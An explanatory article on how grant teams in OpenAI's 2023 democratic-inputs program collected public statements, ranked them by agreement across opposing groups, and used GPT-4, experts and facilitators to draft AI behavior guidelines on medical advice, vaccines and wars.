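# Drafting AI behavior guidelines with collective dialogues and bridging-based ranking

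## What these processes were meant to produce

A behavior guideline is a written instruction on how an AI system should respond in a particular kind of situation, for instance when a user describes chest pain or asks who is to blame for a war. Companies that build chatbots usually write these guidelines themselves, and their staff use them to train and test models. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid ten outside teams to try democratic methods that would let members of the public help decide the guidelines. Three of those teams looked for statements that people on opposite sides of an issue could both accept, hoping to build guidelines from them.

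### Why companies write behavior down

A chatbot learns much of its behavior from human feedback, and the people who give that feedback need to know what to reward. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. When the first version came out in 2024, *Introducing the Model Spec* named the spec's intended users as researchers and AI trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. If two trainers interpret a guideline differently, they will reward different answers and give the model inconsistent feedback.

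The company has since found other uses for the document. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff evaluate models against it, and it gives research, legal and product teams a shared vocabulary for debating changes. People outside the company can check whether odd behavior is a bug or intended. Parts of the text are quite detailed. For example, the assistant should generally go along when a user asks to be roasted, and it should help write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical defense.

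OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs more guidance than a goal like "be helpful and safe", except in fields such as mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Elsewhere, it says, being helpful and safe depends on context and on value judgments that intelligence alone does not supply. If that goal were the only written rule, people would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would end up making the decisions. Developers differ in how much they rely on detailed rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes two ways of guiding a model: clear rules and decision procedures, or good values and judgment that the model applies for itself. Developers write down their guidance under either approach. In this field, a set of written principles that developers use to train or judge a model is called a constitution.

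AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* criticizes a system in which a few people in a few private companies define good behavior, publish high-level specifications, and then apply them behind closed doors. Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, made much the same point about the company in its *Collective Alignment* (2024), arguing that nobody can trust a single small group always to choose well for the rest of humanity. Lee also argued that models that fit local languages and values would sell better, and that models that behave as the public wants would give legislators less reason to take severe action.

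*Living constitutions*, a November 2026 proposal for keeping a constitution under continual public revision, starts from the still-open question of who decides what goes into a model's training.

### The grant program

The program seems to have started with a long talk between Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, about using generative AI to improve deliberation. Tang recalls the talk in a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and says it eventually led to OpenAI's announcement.

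OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), published on 25 May, announced ten grants of $100,000 each from the company's nonprofit arm for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and reach a decision by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, release its code under an open-source license, and publish a report by 20 October. OpenAI planned to pick the winners in mid-July, which left them about three months.

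Applicants could choose from a list of questions or bring their own. The list included when, if ever, AI assistants should give medical, financial or legal advice, and whether answers about women's rights or LGBTQ rights should change with the country of use. OpenAI steered teams toward questions that called for "a nuanced policy proposal" rather than a plain yes or no. It also limited the program to model behavior so that it could alter a model according to a team's recommendations and compare it with the unaltered one. Applications were judged partly on "actionability", or how far someone could act on what the participants said.

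OpenAI wanted usable text, but in the same announcement it put improving the process ahead of any particular answer. It also described the experiments as not binding, at least for the time being, so voting for a guideline did not make it a rule.

Nearly 1,000 applications arrived from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams. In September the teams showed their prototypes to each other and to OpenAI. In the transcript of that day, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), an OpenAI staff member mentions several problems that had come up in talks with the teams, including how to draft a constitution or rules of behavior that are "robust to edge cases and practically useful".

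On 16 January 2024, OpenAI summarized the work in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* and released the teams' code. It also announced a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and encoding it in OpenAI's models, and to pilot the grantees' prototypes. Some press coverage was skeptical. In VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*, the reporter admitted to giggling at the news when OpenAI was busy selling access to its models and fighting copyright suits. After the grants, OpenAI compared the Model Spec with the views of its own survey participants in 2025, and in 2026 it still listed collective alignment among its ways of gathering public feedback.

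### Three teams in search of common ground

Not all of the ten teams sought agreement. OpenAI's (2023) repository of their code includes one project that collected judgments on concrete cases, one that used a chatbot to interview people about their values, and one that condensed many opinions into a short slate meant to represent their range fairly. OpenAI named three teams that sought proposals with strong support across polarized groups.

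In the first process, Collective Dialogues, the company Remesh worked with academics from the universities of Notre Dame and Liverpool. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how they turned large online discussions into policy guidelines for AI assistants. *Aligned* (Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues, 2023) presents the second, a public platform from the company Energize AI for gathering guidelines into a constitution. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports on the third, a chain of online deliberations that the British think tank Chatham House set up with the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community known for involving the public in lawmaking online.

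Konya and colleagues use "collective dialogue" to mean a moderated online session in which many people write answers to open questions and vote on each other's answers. The moderator can also send background material and polls. Participants can all take part at once, which lets the moderator change course after seeing the results, or each can go through a fixed sequence of questions alone.

The voting data then go into some form of bridging, which favors statements accepted across groups that usually disagree. Bridging-based ranking orders statements by this cross-group acceptance. An ordinary vote count can rank a statement first because one large group loves it, even if a smaller group strongly dislikes it. With bridging, the smaller group's dislike lowers the statement's rank.

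Konya and colleagues took the idea from peace negotiations, where mediators often begin by finding what the warring sides already agree on. They combined it with the practice of citizens' assemblies, whose members learn about an issue before they discuss it. An assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while an online dialogue takes hours or days and costs thousands. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that final peace agreements often go beyond the points of consensus and include trade-offs between the sides. Bridging finds common ground but has no step in which one side gives something up to get something else.

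The teams aimed for different products. Konya and colleagues wanted a policy made up of clauses, each one a titled or numbered instruction within a set of guidelines. They judged a policy by its representativeness, meaning how well it reflects what an informed public agrees on, and its quality, meaning that it is clear, unambiguous and in line with expert knowledge. They expected representativeness to come from the public and quality to come mainly from experts.

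Aligned was meant to produce a constitution that could keep changing. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI Grant Program Updates*, participants both propose and assess guidelines. They rate each guideline as helpful or not, and the platform's code, written by Energize AI (2023), selects guidelines using a method adapted from Community Notes, Twitter's system for choosing which user-written corrections to display under a post.

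Devine and colleagues left the form of the product most open. It might be a list of values, technical guidance or suggestions for policymakers, depending on who would read it. Their participants first set an agenda for AI governance in general, and some then took up a narrower question from OpenAI's list, on human rights and local culture.

### Trusted sources, and which ones

Agreement on a clause helps a trainer only if the trainer can use the clause to work out which answer to prefer. Operational specificity is how far a clause settles what the system should do in a given case, so that different readers reach the same verdict. Platitudes have very little of it, and nearly everyone can accept them because they rule out almost nothing.

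An early draft of the medical guidelines from Collective Dialogues had the assistant offer options "based on scientific research from trusted sources", but didn't define a trusted source. Almost everyone wants trusted sources, but people disagree about which ones to trust, as the team's sessions showed. Asked about disputed vaccine information, one participant wanted the assistant to refer people to the CDC, the US public health agency. Another wanted only information from the AMA, the American doctors' association, and a third asked for reputable sources. All three could vote for the draft wording and expect different answers from the assistant.

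Doctors who read the draft asked for a ranking of sources, and the team added one as a new clause. It puts guidelines from medical societies first, followed by meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), single randomized trials, observational studies, and the opinions of individual doctors.

Suppose a user asks whether an herbal supplement prevents migraine. One randomized trial found that it does, but the neurologists' society advises against it. Under the draft wording, two careful readers could reach opposite conclusions, since both sources are respectable. Under the ranking, the society's advice comes first. The ranking still leaves open whether the assistant should mention the trial at all, and what it should do if the society wrote its advice ten years before the trial or if two societies disagree. The ranked clause is much more specific than the draft, but how specific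 it is depends on the case.

The ranking is also easier to object to than the phrase "trusted sources." Someone who trusts a family doctor over any professional body can readily accept the phrase but has a reason to vote against the ranking.

Kevin Feng, a doctoral student on another grant team, spoke in the same OpenAI talk as Lee and gave a political example of a guideline that sounds reasonable but is hard to apply. Under the guideline, the model should consider both sides of controversial political issues. In Feng's example, a user asks how the Green Party's position on carbon emission rules compares with those of the New Democrats, the Liberals and the Conservatives. These are four Canadian parties, and the guideline doesn't specify which two "sides" the model should consider.

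A detailed guideline can still get broad agreement. For example, the vaccine guidelines from Collective Dialogues include an instruction to always suggest consulting a medical professional, which is hard to misread and which few people would mind. People can also disagree about vague statements. Participants in Recursive Public were divided over whether AI tools in very religious countries should reflect local traditions, even though that statement leaves almost everything about the answers open. It therefore takes testing to find out whether people still broadly agree on a clause once it is detailed enough to act on.

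Some grantees also doubted that their processes produced policies ready for direct use. Konya and colleagues write that such policies often need "tighter" language than their process produces, with clear definitions and more care over edge cases and loopholes. Devine and colleagues warn that public consensus on broad questions may break down when people face narrower decisions. Rappler, a Philippine news organization and another of the ten grantees, gathered at least 95 policy ideas and found that language models had trouble producing enforceable ones, so human experts had to supply the detail.

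The process starts by collecting statements and ranking them by how well opposing groups accept them. Drafters turn the highest-ranked statements into clauses and revise them with experts and the public. A larger sample then votes on the finished text. After the vote, someone still has to test the clauses on real cases and use them to train or evaluate a model.

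## Collecting statements and ranking them by agreement across groups

All three teams collected short statements from participants, but in different ways. Collective Dialogues ran its sessions on Remesh's online platform and took participants through several steps before asking them what an AI assistant should do.

### A dialogue on Remesh, step by step

Konya and colleagues began each run by choosing one question, such as how AI assistants should handle requests for medical advice, and a population to represent, which was always the US public. The question had to be narrow because, they say, the process works only for issues that the general public can learn about quickly.

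The team recruited 250 people for the first medical dialogue and 300 each for the dialogues on vaccines and on wars. They came from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid study participants, and the team balanced the sample against census figures. Participants earned $12 to $15 an hour, and about 90% finished.

Each dialogue followed a discussion guide, a planned sequence of messages, polls and open questions. It opened with questions about age, religion, political party and other traits, which the team needed later to compare groups. Participants then read about AI assistants and the issue, shared experiences, and weighed tradeoffs before the moderator asked what they wanted the assistant to do. Everyone read the same material regardless of how much they already knew, which the team lists as a limitation.

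For each open question, participants typed an answer, voted on whether they agreed with other people's answers, and chose the answer they preferred from each pair they were shown. The votes record whether someone can accept a statement, which pair choices can't show because a person may prefer one statement while accepting both or neither. The team ranked statements by agreement, so a statement that people merely tolerate scores the same as one they love if equally many people agree with it.

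In a live session, each cycle lasts a few minutes. Participants then see what share of the group agreed with their own answer, along with a few answers that represent the range of opinion. The moderator sees the agreement figures for every answer, overall and by demographic group, and can immediately ask a follow-up question. For instance, if many people wrote that the assistant should use "good sources", the moderator could ask which sources they meant.

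An unmoderated session is easier to organize, but participants vote only on answers from earlier participants and don't find out how the group voted on their own. The organizers can change a question midway, though only later participants see the new version. Konya and colleagues typically used this format for a later dialogue in which people commented on a draft, because they had less need to improvise.

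### Predicting the votes nobody cast

A question put to 270 people can produce about 270 answers, and few people will read them all. Each full run of Collective Dialogues included three dialogues and produced around 5,000 answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 per answer. Elicitation inference predicts how each participant would have voted on the statements they never saw.

Remesh's main model for this combines a language model with a latent factor model, a statistical method that describes people and items by a few numbers learned from past choices. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, describe a published version. The language model turns each statement j into a list of numbers e_j that reflects its meaning, so that similar statements get similar lists. From the votes people did cast, the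 model then learns a list of numbers u_i for each participant i, and a matrix W that converts the statement's numbers into a form it can compare with the participant's. The predicted chance that participant i agrees with statement j is

σ(u_i · Wᵀe_j)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose someone agreed with "link to the CDC" but never saw "send people to official health agencies". The two statements have similar meanings, so the model will probably predict agreement with both. Once it has predicted all the missing votes, Remesh can report what share of women or of people over 55 agree with any statement, even if only a handful of them read it.

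These predictions can be wrong in ways that affect bridging. Lequeu and colleagues tested several models on data from online consultations, including three Remesh dialogues with about 300 participants each. People in those dialogues had cast only about 2% of the possible agreement votes, or roughly six per statement. The researchers hid some of the real votes and had each model predict them. A model's accuracy on individual votes had very little to do with whether it got the overall approval of statements right.

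The researchers also measured error by group. For each statement, they found the group with the largest gap between predicted and real approval, then averaged those gaps over all statements. Even for the best model, the average was 21.7 percentage points. Some of that may be noise, because there were few hidden votes for each combination of group and statement. The tested version of Remesh's model also lacked a component that adapts to the context of each dialogue. Even so, models of this type offered the best balance between accuracy and distortion, so switching to one of the other methods would not have solved the problem.

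Suppose, as an extreme case, that all religious participants agree with a statement and all nonreligious participants reject it. A model with too few votes to tell the groups apart might predict 50% agreement in both. The statement would then wrongly appear equally acceptable to both groups.

### Open calls for statements

Aligned had no moderator and no fixed session. Participants proposed guidelines directly, so the platform collected text already written as instructions. According to an attendee's notes from OpenAI's September event, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an AI system then refined each proposal and avoided partisan language. Shaotran and colleagues report that 680 people took part in the first tests and that the platform produced a constitution of 30 guidelines.

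The rewording step probably helped guidelines win support across groups. A rater who dislikes a slogan from the other party may accept the same instruction in neutral words. Because of the rewording, people also rated text that differed slightly from what its proposer wrote.

For Recursive Public, Devine and colleagues recruited participants through a website, newsletters, social media and personal contacts. They followed vTaiwan's practice of seeking out relevant perspectives and did not try to match census demographics. They gathered an international cohort of 528 people, a youth cohort of 327 and a Taiwanese cohort of 212. The international cohort came from 52 countries, but 52% of its members were in the UK, about 65% were men, and half worked in or around AI.

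These participants used Polis, an open-source tool for large online discussions. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Organizers write a few seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time, vote to agree, disagree or pass, and can add statements of their own. The software picks the next statement partly at random, but favors statements that are new, may build consensus, or help show where a participant stands relative to others. Unlike on Remesh, where the moderator chooses the questions, Polis participants decide among themselves what they vote on.

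In the international cohort's agenda-setting round, Devine and colleagues found that 307 of 389 statements had at least 70% agreement and 171 had at least 90%. On the narrower question about human rights and local culture, only 2 of the youth cohort's 51 statements reached 70%. Based on contrasts like this, the team warns that consensus may break down on narrow questions. But 43 of the Taiwanese cohort's 75 statements on the same narrow question reached 70%. Agreement seems to depend on who takes part and what they happen to write, as well as on how narrow the question is.

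The project did not produce behavior guidelines. For the agenda-setting round, the team used Talk to the City, a tool that groups statements by meaning, and an analyst described nine clusters with names such as "Digital Rights" and "AI and Power". The popular statements in them mostly concern what governments and companies should do. For example, 75 people agreed and 6 disagreed that legislation is needed to ensure transparency in the use of AI. A trainer could make little use of that statement when comparing two chatbot answers.

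The youth cohort's discussion came closer to model behavior. The team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, sort the statements into three themes. Among those who agreed or disagreed, statements favoring universal principles drew 77% agreement and statements favoring adaptation to local norms drew 71%. The most popular theme, at 93%, was support for careful regulation of AI, with no position on universal principles versus local norms. Claude also suggested "possible paths forward", such as anchoring ethical principles in human rights law while using cultural expertise to apply them locally. That suggestion doesn't specify what the model should say when the law and the culture conflict.

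A few statements were specific enough for a drafter to turn into clauses. For example, participants voted 207 to 55 against ChatGPT giving different answers on women's rights depending on the country. But they also voted 144 to 106 for AI tools in very religious countries to reflect local religious traditions in their answers. The two results conflict if a user in such a country asks whether a wife must obey her husband.

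### Scoring a statement by its least favorable group

Recursive Public's headline figures count total agreement. Collective Dialogues ranked its statements by max-min bridging agreement, which is the agreement a statement gets in the group that likes it least. If a_ij is the share of group j that agrees with statement i, and there are N groups, the score is

b_i = min(a_i1, ..., a_iN)

A statement that 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with scores 40%, so it ranks below one that 55% of each party agrees with, even if the second statement has less support overall. Konya and colleagues used groups defined by age, gender, religion, race and political party in their experiments. They compare the score to the philosopher John Rawls's way of judging a society by its worst-off members, with groups in place of individuals.

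The team acknowledges two drawbacks. The score ignores group size, and it depends entirely on the least favorable group. If every other group moves from 60% to 95%, the score doesn't change. The score is also prone to chance error, because the lowest of many estimates will often come from a group whose figure happened to be too low. Adding small groups therefore tends to lower scores even if opinions are the same everywhere.

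Konya and colleagues therefore propose a more general metric, a weighted average of the groups' agreement:

R_i = Σ_j w_ij a_ij / Σ_j w_ij, where w_ij = e^(α(b_i − a_ij)) × s_j^β

Here s_j is the share of the population in group j. The parameter β sets how much group size counts. At β = 1 a group counts in proportion to its size, and at β = 0 all groups count equally. The parameter α sets how much extra weight the average gives to groups that dislike the statement, with none at α = 0. As α grows, every group above the minimum loses weight, until only the least favorable group counts.

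In a hypothetical population, one group makes up 80% and another 20%. Statement A gets 90% agreement in the large group and 30% in the small one. Statement B gets 65% in both.

| Setting | What it favors | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 | Overall agreement | 78% | 65% |
| α = 0, β = 1/2 | Overall agreement, with extra weight for small groups | 70% | 65% |
| α = 0, β = 0 | The plain average of the groups | 60% | 65% |
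| α = 5, β = 0 | Mainly the least favorable group | 33% | 65% |
| α → ∞, β = 0 | Only the least favorable group (max-min) | 30% | 65% |

A wins in the first two rows and B wins in the rest, although the votes are the same in every row. Konya and colleagues leave open which setting is right and suggest that it may depend on the situation. They used plain max-min for the three policies.

All these versions require someone to choose the groups beforehand, and a demographic group's score can obscure disagreement among its members. OpenAI reported that every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who felt strongly that restricting what AI assistants may answer was wrong. If those people are spread evenly across ages and parties, they lower every group's score by a few points, and their objection doesn't appear as a low score in any one group.

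Polis tries to find such groups from the votes. It fills in each missing vote with the statement's average, places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted, and sorts them into two to five opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how to score a statement. Each group's number of agree votes plus 1 is divided by its total number of votes plus 2, and the results for all groups are multiplied together. The added numbers keep a few votes from counting as certainty, so a group with four agree votes out of four gets 5/6, and a group with no votes gets 1/2.

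Like max-min, this product is low if even one small group firmly opposes a statement. Unlike max-min, it also rises when the friendlier groups become more favorable. A statement with 90% and 50% agreement in two groups gets 0.45, while one with 55% in both gets 0.30, so Polis ranks the first higher and max-min ranks the second higher. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the measure can vary a lot with how the software forms the groups.

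### How Aligned separates agreement from viewpoint

Aligned needs no groups at all. Like Community Notes, it looks for approval from people "from different points of view", as X, formerly Twitter, puts it. The difficulty is to know people's points of view without asking them. The code from Energize AI estimates them from the pattern of ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = global mean + user intercept + guideline intercept + (user vector × guideline vector)

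The global mean is a baseline for all ratings. The user intercept captures how generous a person's ratings are, since some people mark nearly everything as helpful. In this code, the user vector and the guideline vector are each a single number, and together they capture viewpoint. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for. The program adjusts all of them until the predictions come close to the real ratings, with a penalty on large values.

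The guideline intercept is the part of a guideline's popularity that remains after accounting for generous raters and shared viewpoints. Ignoring the penalties for simplicity, suppose the global mean is 0.4, the raters are all about equally generous, and their user vectors are either +1 or −1. If 90% of each camp likes a guideline, the model can match that with a guideline intercept of 0.5 and a guideline vector of 0. If everyone in the +1 camp likes another guideline but only 20% of the −1 camp does, the best fit is an intercept of 0.2 and a vector of 0.4, predicting 1.0 and 0.2 for the two camps.

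If the +1 camp makes up 80% of the raters, the divisive guideline gets a raw approval of 84%. Its intercept can still stay at 0.2, because the viewpoint term accounts for the larger camp's enthusiasm. This keeps a guideline from ranking highly just because the larger camp likes it.

However, the model uses only one number for viewpoint, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. Raters might split by party on some guidelines and by their attitude to AI restrictions on others, and a single scale can't correctly represent both splits.

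The code accepts a guideline into the constitution if it meets three conditions:

- its intercept is above 0.375;
- it has at least 5 ratings;
- at least 80% of its ratings are "helpful".

Each accepted guideline then gets a consensus score:

consensus score = (1.1 − approval) × intercept + approval − 0.1

A statement with an approval of 0.85 and an intercept of 0.40 scores 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 = 0.85. Around these values, the score depends more on raw approval than on the intercept, since raising approval by 0.1 adds 0.06 and raising the intercept by 0.1 adds only 0.025. The intercept matters mostly for whether a statement qualifies to be scored.

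A minimum of five ratings is very low. Four approvals out of five meet the 80% condition, but a standard 95% interval for the true approval rate runs from about 38% to 96%. A guideline that exactly half of all users liked would still get at least four approvals from five random raters almost one time in five. On a platform where anyone can propose guidelines, some would meet this condition by luck. The five raters may also all share a viewpoint, which would make it hard for the model to separate viewpoint from general agreement.

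The intercept condition doesn't fully make up for this. The penalty on a guideline's intercept grows in step with its number of ratings, so the method treats a guideline with 5 ratings no more cautiously than one with 500. The code also starts each new guideline's intercept at a random value between 0 and 1 and adjusts it gradually, most slowly for guidelines with few ratings. The saved run in the published code stopped after 100 steps, so a new guideline's intercept could still partly reflect its random starting value. Five ratings is only the minimum, though, and guidelines that stayed on the platform for weeks may have collected many more.

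### Eleven answers about vaccines

The Collective Dialogues paper includes a screenshot of real results that shows what a max-min ranking picks up and what it misses. The moderator had asked how the AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus or there is widespread debate. The screenshot lists eleven answers, all with 55% agreement among the 273 participants, and gives figures for seven groups defined by age, religion and gender. A total vote count can't separate these answers. Their lowest group figures can, and seven of them look like this:

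| Answer, in short | Least favorable group shown | Agreement in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Give all available information and refer people to the CDC | Under 34 | 46% |
| Give only information from the AMA | Under 34 | 46% |
| Admit the lack of consensus and give sources for all viewpoints | Not religious | 48% |
| Say there is a debate and describe the arguments on each side | Not religious | 51% |
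| State only well-known facts from both sides | Under 34 | 51% |
| Nobody should take the vaccine before proper human studies | 55 and over | 51% |
| Steer clear of the topic and leave it to professionals | Female | 51% |

Max-min ranks the CDC answer lower because younger participants agreed with it less than older participants, 63% of whom agreed. Describing each side's arguments ranks above it. Bridging is meant to produce this result, and a team looking for common ground would want to know that the CDC divides people by age.

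But the answer that the assistant should avoid the topic altogether also scores 51%. An assistant can't describe the arguments about a vaccine and also avoid the subject. Max-min scores each statement separately, so it can't detect conflicts between them. Some participants may have agreed with both. The answer about human studies also scores 51%, although it is a view about vaccines, not an instruction for the assistant. Two answers with nearly the same instruction, to be open about the debate and present the different sides, score three points apart.

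The scores don't track how specific a statement is as an instruction either. "Steer clear" and "Well-known facts from both sides" both score 51%. The first is quite specific, since almost any two readers would agree on whether an assistant had followed it, while the second leaves the reader to decide which facts are well known and how many sides there are. Eleven answers with the same total can't show whether vague statements do better in general.

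These were middling answers, and the team drafted from the highest-scoring ones. In one of the paper's examples, the answer behind a draft clause had a bridging agreement of 60%. A language model turned such answers into draft clauses, and the organizers then chose among them, which gave them a chance to remove contradictions that remained after the ranking.

The gaps in the table are also small compared with the uncertainty. The under-34 group had 82 members, so the difference between 46% and 51% is about four people. Even if all 82 had voted, the margin of error on the 46% would be about ±11 points. The margin is wider for smaller groups. A sample of 300 with the racial makeup the team reports would include about 45 Black participants, with a margin of roughly ±15 points.

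Most of the 82 people under 34 probably never saw the CDC answer. If it received about 20 votes, the average for the run, only about six would have come from that group, and elicitation inference predicted the rest of the group's votes.

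## Turning ranked statements into clauses and revising them

Konya and colleagues built an automated pipeline that used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to write the first draft of every Collective Dialogues policy by turning the best-ranked answers into clauses. Experts and the public then revised the clauses. The team used AI mainly to save time. In OpenAI's transcript of the September event, a team member estimates that the same work might take six months in a peacekeeping setting, compared with two weeks using GPT tools.

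### From top answers to draft clauses

The pipeline starts from the open questions near the end of the first dialogue, where participants wrote what they wanted the assistant to do. For each question:

1. The pipeline selects the answers with the highest max-min bridging agreement, the score set by the group that likes an answer least.
2. GPT-4 summarizes the ideas in those answers.
3. A second prompt gives GPT-4 the summary, the answers themselves and two sample clauses that the team considered high in quality. GPT-4 then writes a set of new clauses.
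4. For each new clause, the pipeline looks for the one answer that best supports it, using a measure of similarity in meaning and another GPT-4 prompt.
5. GPT-4 judges how far that answer entails the clause, and the pipeline converts the judgment to a number from 0 to 1.

One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first has to accept the second. The pipeline multiplies the entailment number by the answer's agreement figure:

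justification score = entailment × bridging agreement of the matched answer

A clause scores high only if a widely accepted answer strongly supports it. The pipeline then merges the clauses from all the questions into one list, highest scores first, with each clause's matched answer next to it. The facilitators (the team members who run the process) can therefore check every clause against a participant's answer.

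### A vaccine answer and the clause GPT-4 made from it

Konya and colleagues print one such pair, from the vaccine run. The participant's answer and the clause differ in four ways:

| | Participant's answer | GPT-4's clause |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | When a user clearly means to use the information for a health decision | Always |
| Which sources | Reputable medical sources | Reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies |
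| What to do with them | Give priority to information from them | Link to them |
| Medical professionals | Stress the importance of consulting one | Not mentioned |

GPT-4's judgment was 0.8 and the answer's bridging agreement was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The 0.6 means that, by Remesh's estimate, at least 60% of each demographic group agreed with the participant's answer. The 0.48 does not mean that 48% of people supported the clause, since nobody had voted on it yet.

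Under the strict definition, the answer doesn't entail the clause, because someone can believe that people deciding on their own vaccination need reputable sources and have no opinion on whether the assistant should give links to a student writing about smallpox. An entailment score of 0.8 is generous for a clause that extends the instruction to cases the participant left out. Multiplying the two numbers also lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. An exact copy of an answer with 48% bridging agreement would tie with this clause, which is a loose version of a more popular answer.

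The added studies may have come from another participant who asked for peer-reviewed research, since GPT-4 wrote from the whole list of top answers. The missing condition is harder to justify because it distinguished one kind of user from another, and the revisions never restored it. The final vaccine policy has the assistant suggest a medical professional every time, so it should suggest one even to a user who asks how Edward Jenner tested the first smallpox vaccine. Other participants may have wanted that, but the one in the example asked for it only when a health decision was at stake.

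The rewriting made this instruction broader without making it vaguer. A trainer can check whether an answer contains links more easily than whether it gives "priority" to good information. The trainer also no longer has to guess what the user intends. The vaguest word in the clause, "reputable", came from the participant.

### How drafting can add vagueness

The two sample clauses in the prompt probably did more to make the drafts general. One, titled "Maintain the highest epistemic standards", asks for information that is "accurate, well-sourced, and contextually appropriate" and then has a sentence about building trust. Hardly anyone would disagree with it, and it would give little help to a trainer comparing two decent answers about vaccines. The other rules out at least one behavior, since it asks the assistant to help users engage with political topics "in a meaningful way" instead of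 persuading them of a viewpoint.

Language models tend to copy the form of the examples they are given. Like the samples, GPT-4's vaccine clause has a short title followed by a general instruction. If the samples had named a source or described a situation, GPT-4 might have kept the participant's condition. Konya and colleagues don't report comparing different samples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

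The justification score doesn't penalize GPT-4 for leaving out detail when it drafts a clause. Suppose an answer asks the assistant to send people to the CDC, and the CDC counts as a good source. The answer then supports the clause "send people to good sources" as fully as it supports "send people to the CDC", so GPT-4 can leave out the CDC without lowering the score. Adding a detail that the answer lacks does lower the score, unless another answer supports that detail.

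Some of the detail was probably lost before GPT-4 received any input. Several vaccine answers with 55% overall agreement named the CDC, the AMA or the World Health Organization, but the final policy names none of them. Those answers had middling agreement, so the ranking may have kept them out of the prompt. The process could produce clauses that name organizations, since the policy on wars gives Reuters and the Associated Press as examples of reputable sources.

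Lazar and Manuali (2024) suggest in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that people may approve of AI-written consensus statements because the statements are "simply vague enough to obscure disagreement". They also cite a test in which language models summarized public comments to a US government agency and often made small but significant changes to their meaning. GPT-4 made a change of this kind in its vaccine clause.

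Lazar and Manuali also point to evidence that models summarize common points adequately but miss rare, informative ones. This objection applies less well to Collective Dialogues, where the ranking had already removed most rare opinions on purpose and GPT-4 received the top answers in full alongside the summary. The summary could still lose details from popular answers. If five answers ask for good sources and one adds a condition, a summary of all five may well omit the condition.

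### Choosing 7 to 15 clauses

The pipeline typically produced 30 to 40 clauses. The facilitators kept 7 to 15, looking for clauses that were diverse, coherent and well justified by the matched answers. They did not select for specificity, because experts address clarity and ambiguity in the next step.

This is the first step where a person decides by hand what stays in the policy. A facilitator could have restored the condition that the vaccine clause had lost, or dropped a clause for being empty. A facilitator could also have preferred clauses that matched their own views, since scores as close as 0.48 and 0.45 don't settle which clause to keep.

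Konya and colleagues acknowledge how much the process depends on the facilitators, who also write the background material, set the questions, choose the experts, decide which edits to make, and pick the arguments that voters will read. They write that a biased or ignorant facilitator could damage the legitimacy of the process, and they propose strict guides, more automation and more transparency. A strict guide would make the choices more consistent between runs, but someone would still have to decide how the guide should treat, for instance, a popular clause that rules nothing out.

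In its January 2024 summary of the grant program, OpenAI described "expert curation of AI-generated policy clauses" as one of the steps that kept the process trustworthy. In the paper, the facilitators selected the clauses, and the outside experts saw only those the facilitators had kept.

### What the experts changed

The experts, whom the facilitators found through their personal networks, included AI policy specialists, doctors and medical researchers, UN staff, and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan dialogues about vaccines. The experts suggested wording and pointed out gaps or awkward cases, and the facilitators then edited the policy. They could repeat this process for several rounds.

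Experts contributed after the public did. According to the notes in *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day*, the team's hypothesis was that a process should first get content that represents the public and then improve its quality. The experts therefore worked mostly on subjects that participants had already raised. If they had written a first draft for the public to react to, they would have decided what the public discussed.

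The team documents one expert change in detail, the ranking of medical evidence that settled what "trusted sources" meant. It began as a doctor's bracketed remark that there is "sort of a scientific hierarchy". The new clause keeps the doctor's exact order but drops "sort of", describes the top of the list as the most trustworthy, and changes "opinion" to the opinions of doctors. These edits turned the doctor's rule of thumb into a fixed order for the assistant to follow.

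Participants had named institutions such as the CDC and the AMA, while the doctor named types of evidence. The public probably wouldn't have supplied the same detail, since most people have no reason to know how a meta-analysis differs from an observational study. Naming types of evidence avoids a vote on the CDC, but the ranking still doesn't identify which societies count.

The facilitators added the ranking as a separate clause and left the phrase "trusted sources" in place. The rest of the clause containing that phrase also changed. The early draft had the assistant provide options, while in the final version it must not give a diagnosis or treatment advice and should provide a diverse range of information with links. Konya and colleagues don't say who made those edits.

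The vaccine policy lists the same five kinds of evidence in the same order, so the team probably carried the ranking over from one policy to the other. In the vaccine policy, the ranking is in the clause on trusted sources, and two later clauses refer back to "Trusted Sources (defined earlier)", so anyone applying them knows where to find it.

Experts also seem to have influenced the policy on wars. One clause has the assistant explain the legal obligations of the user's "member state", a term that UN staff often use but few members of the public would use for their own country. The experts may have supplied the whole clause or only the vocabulary.

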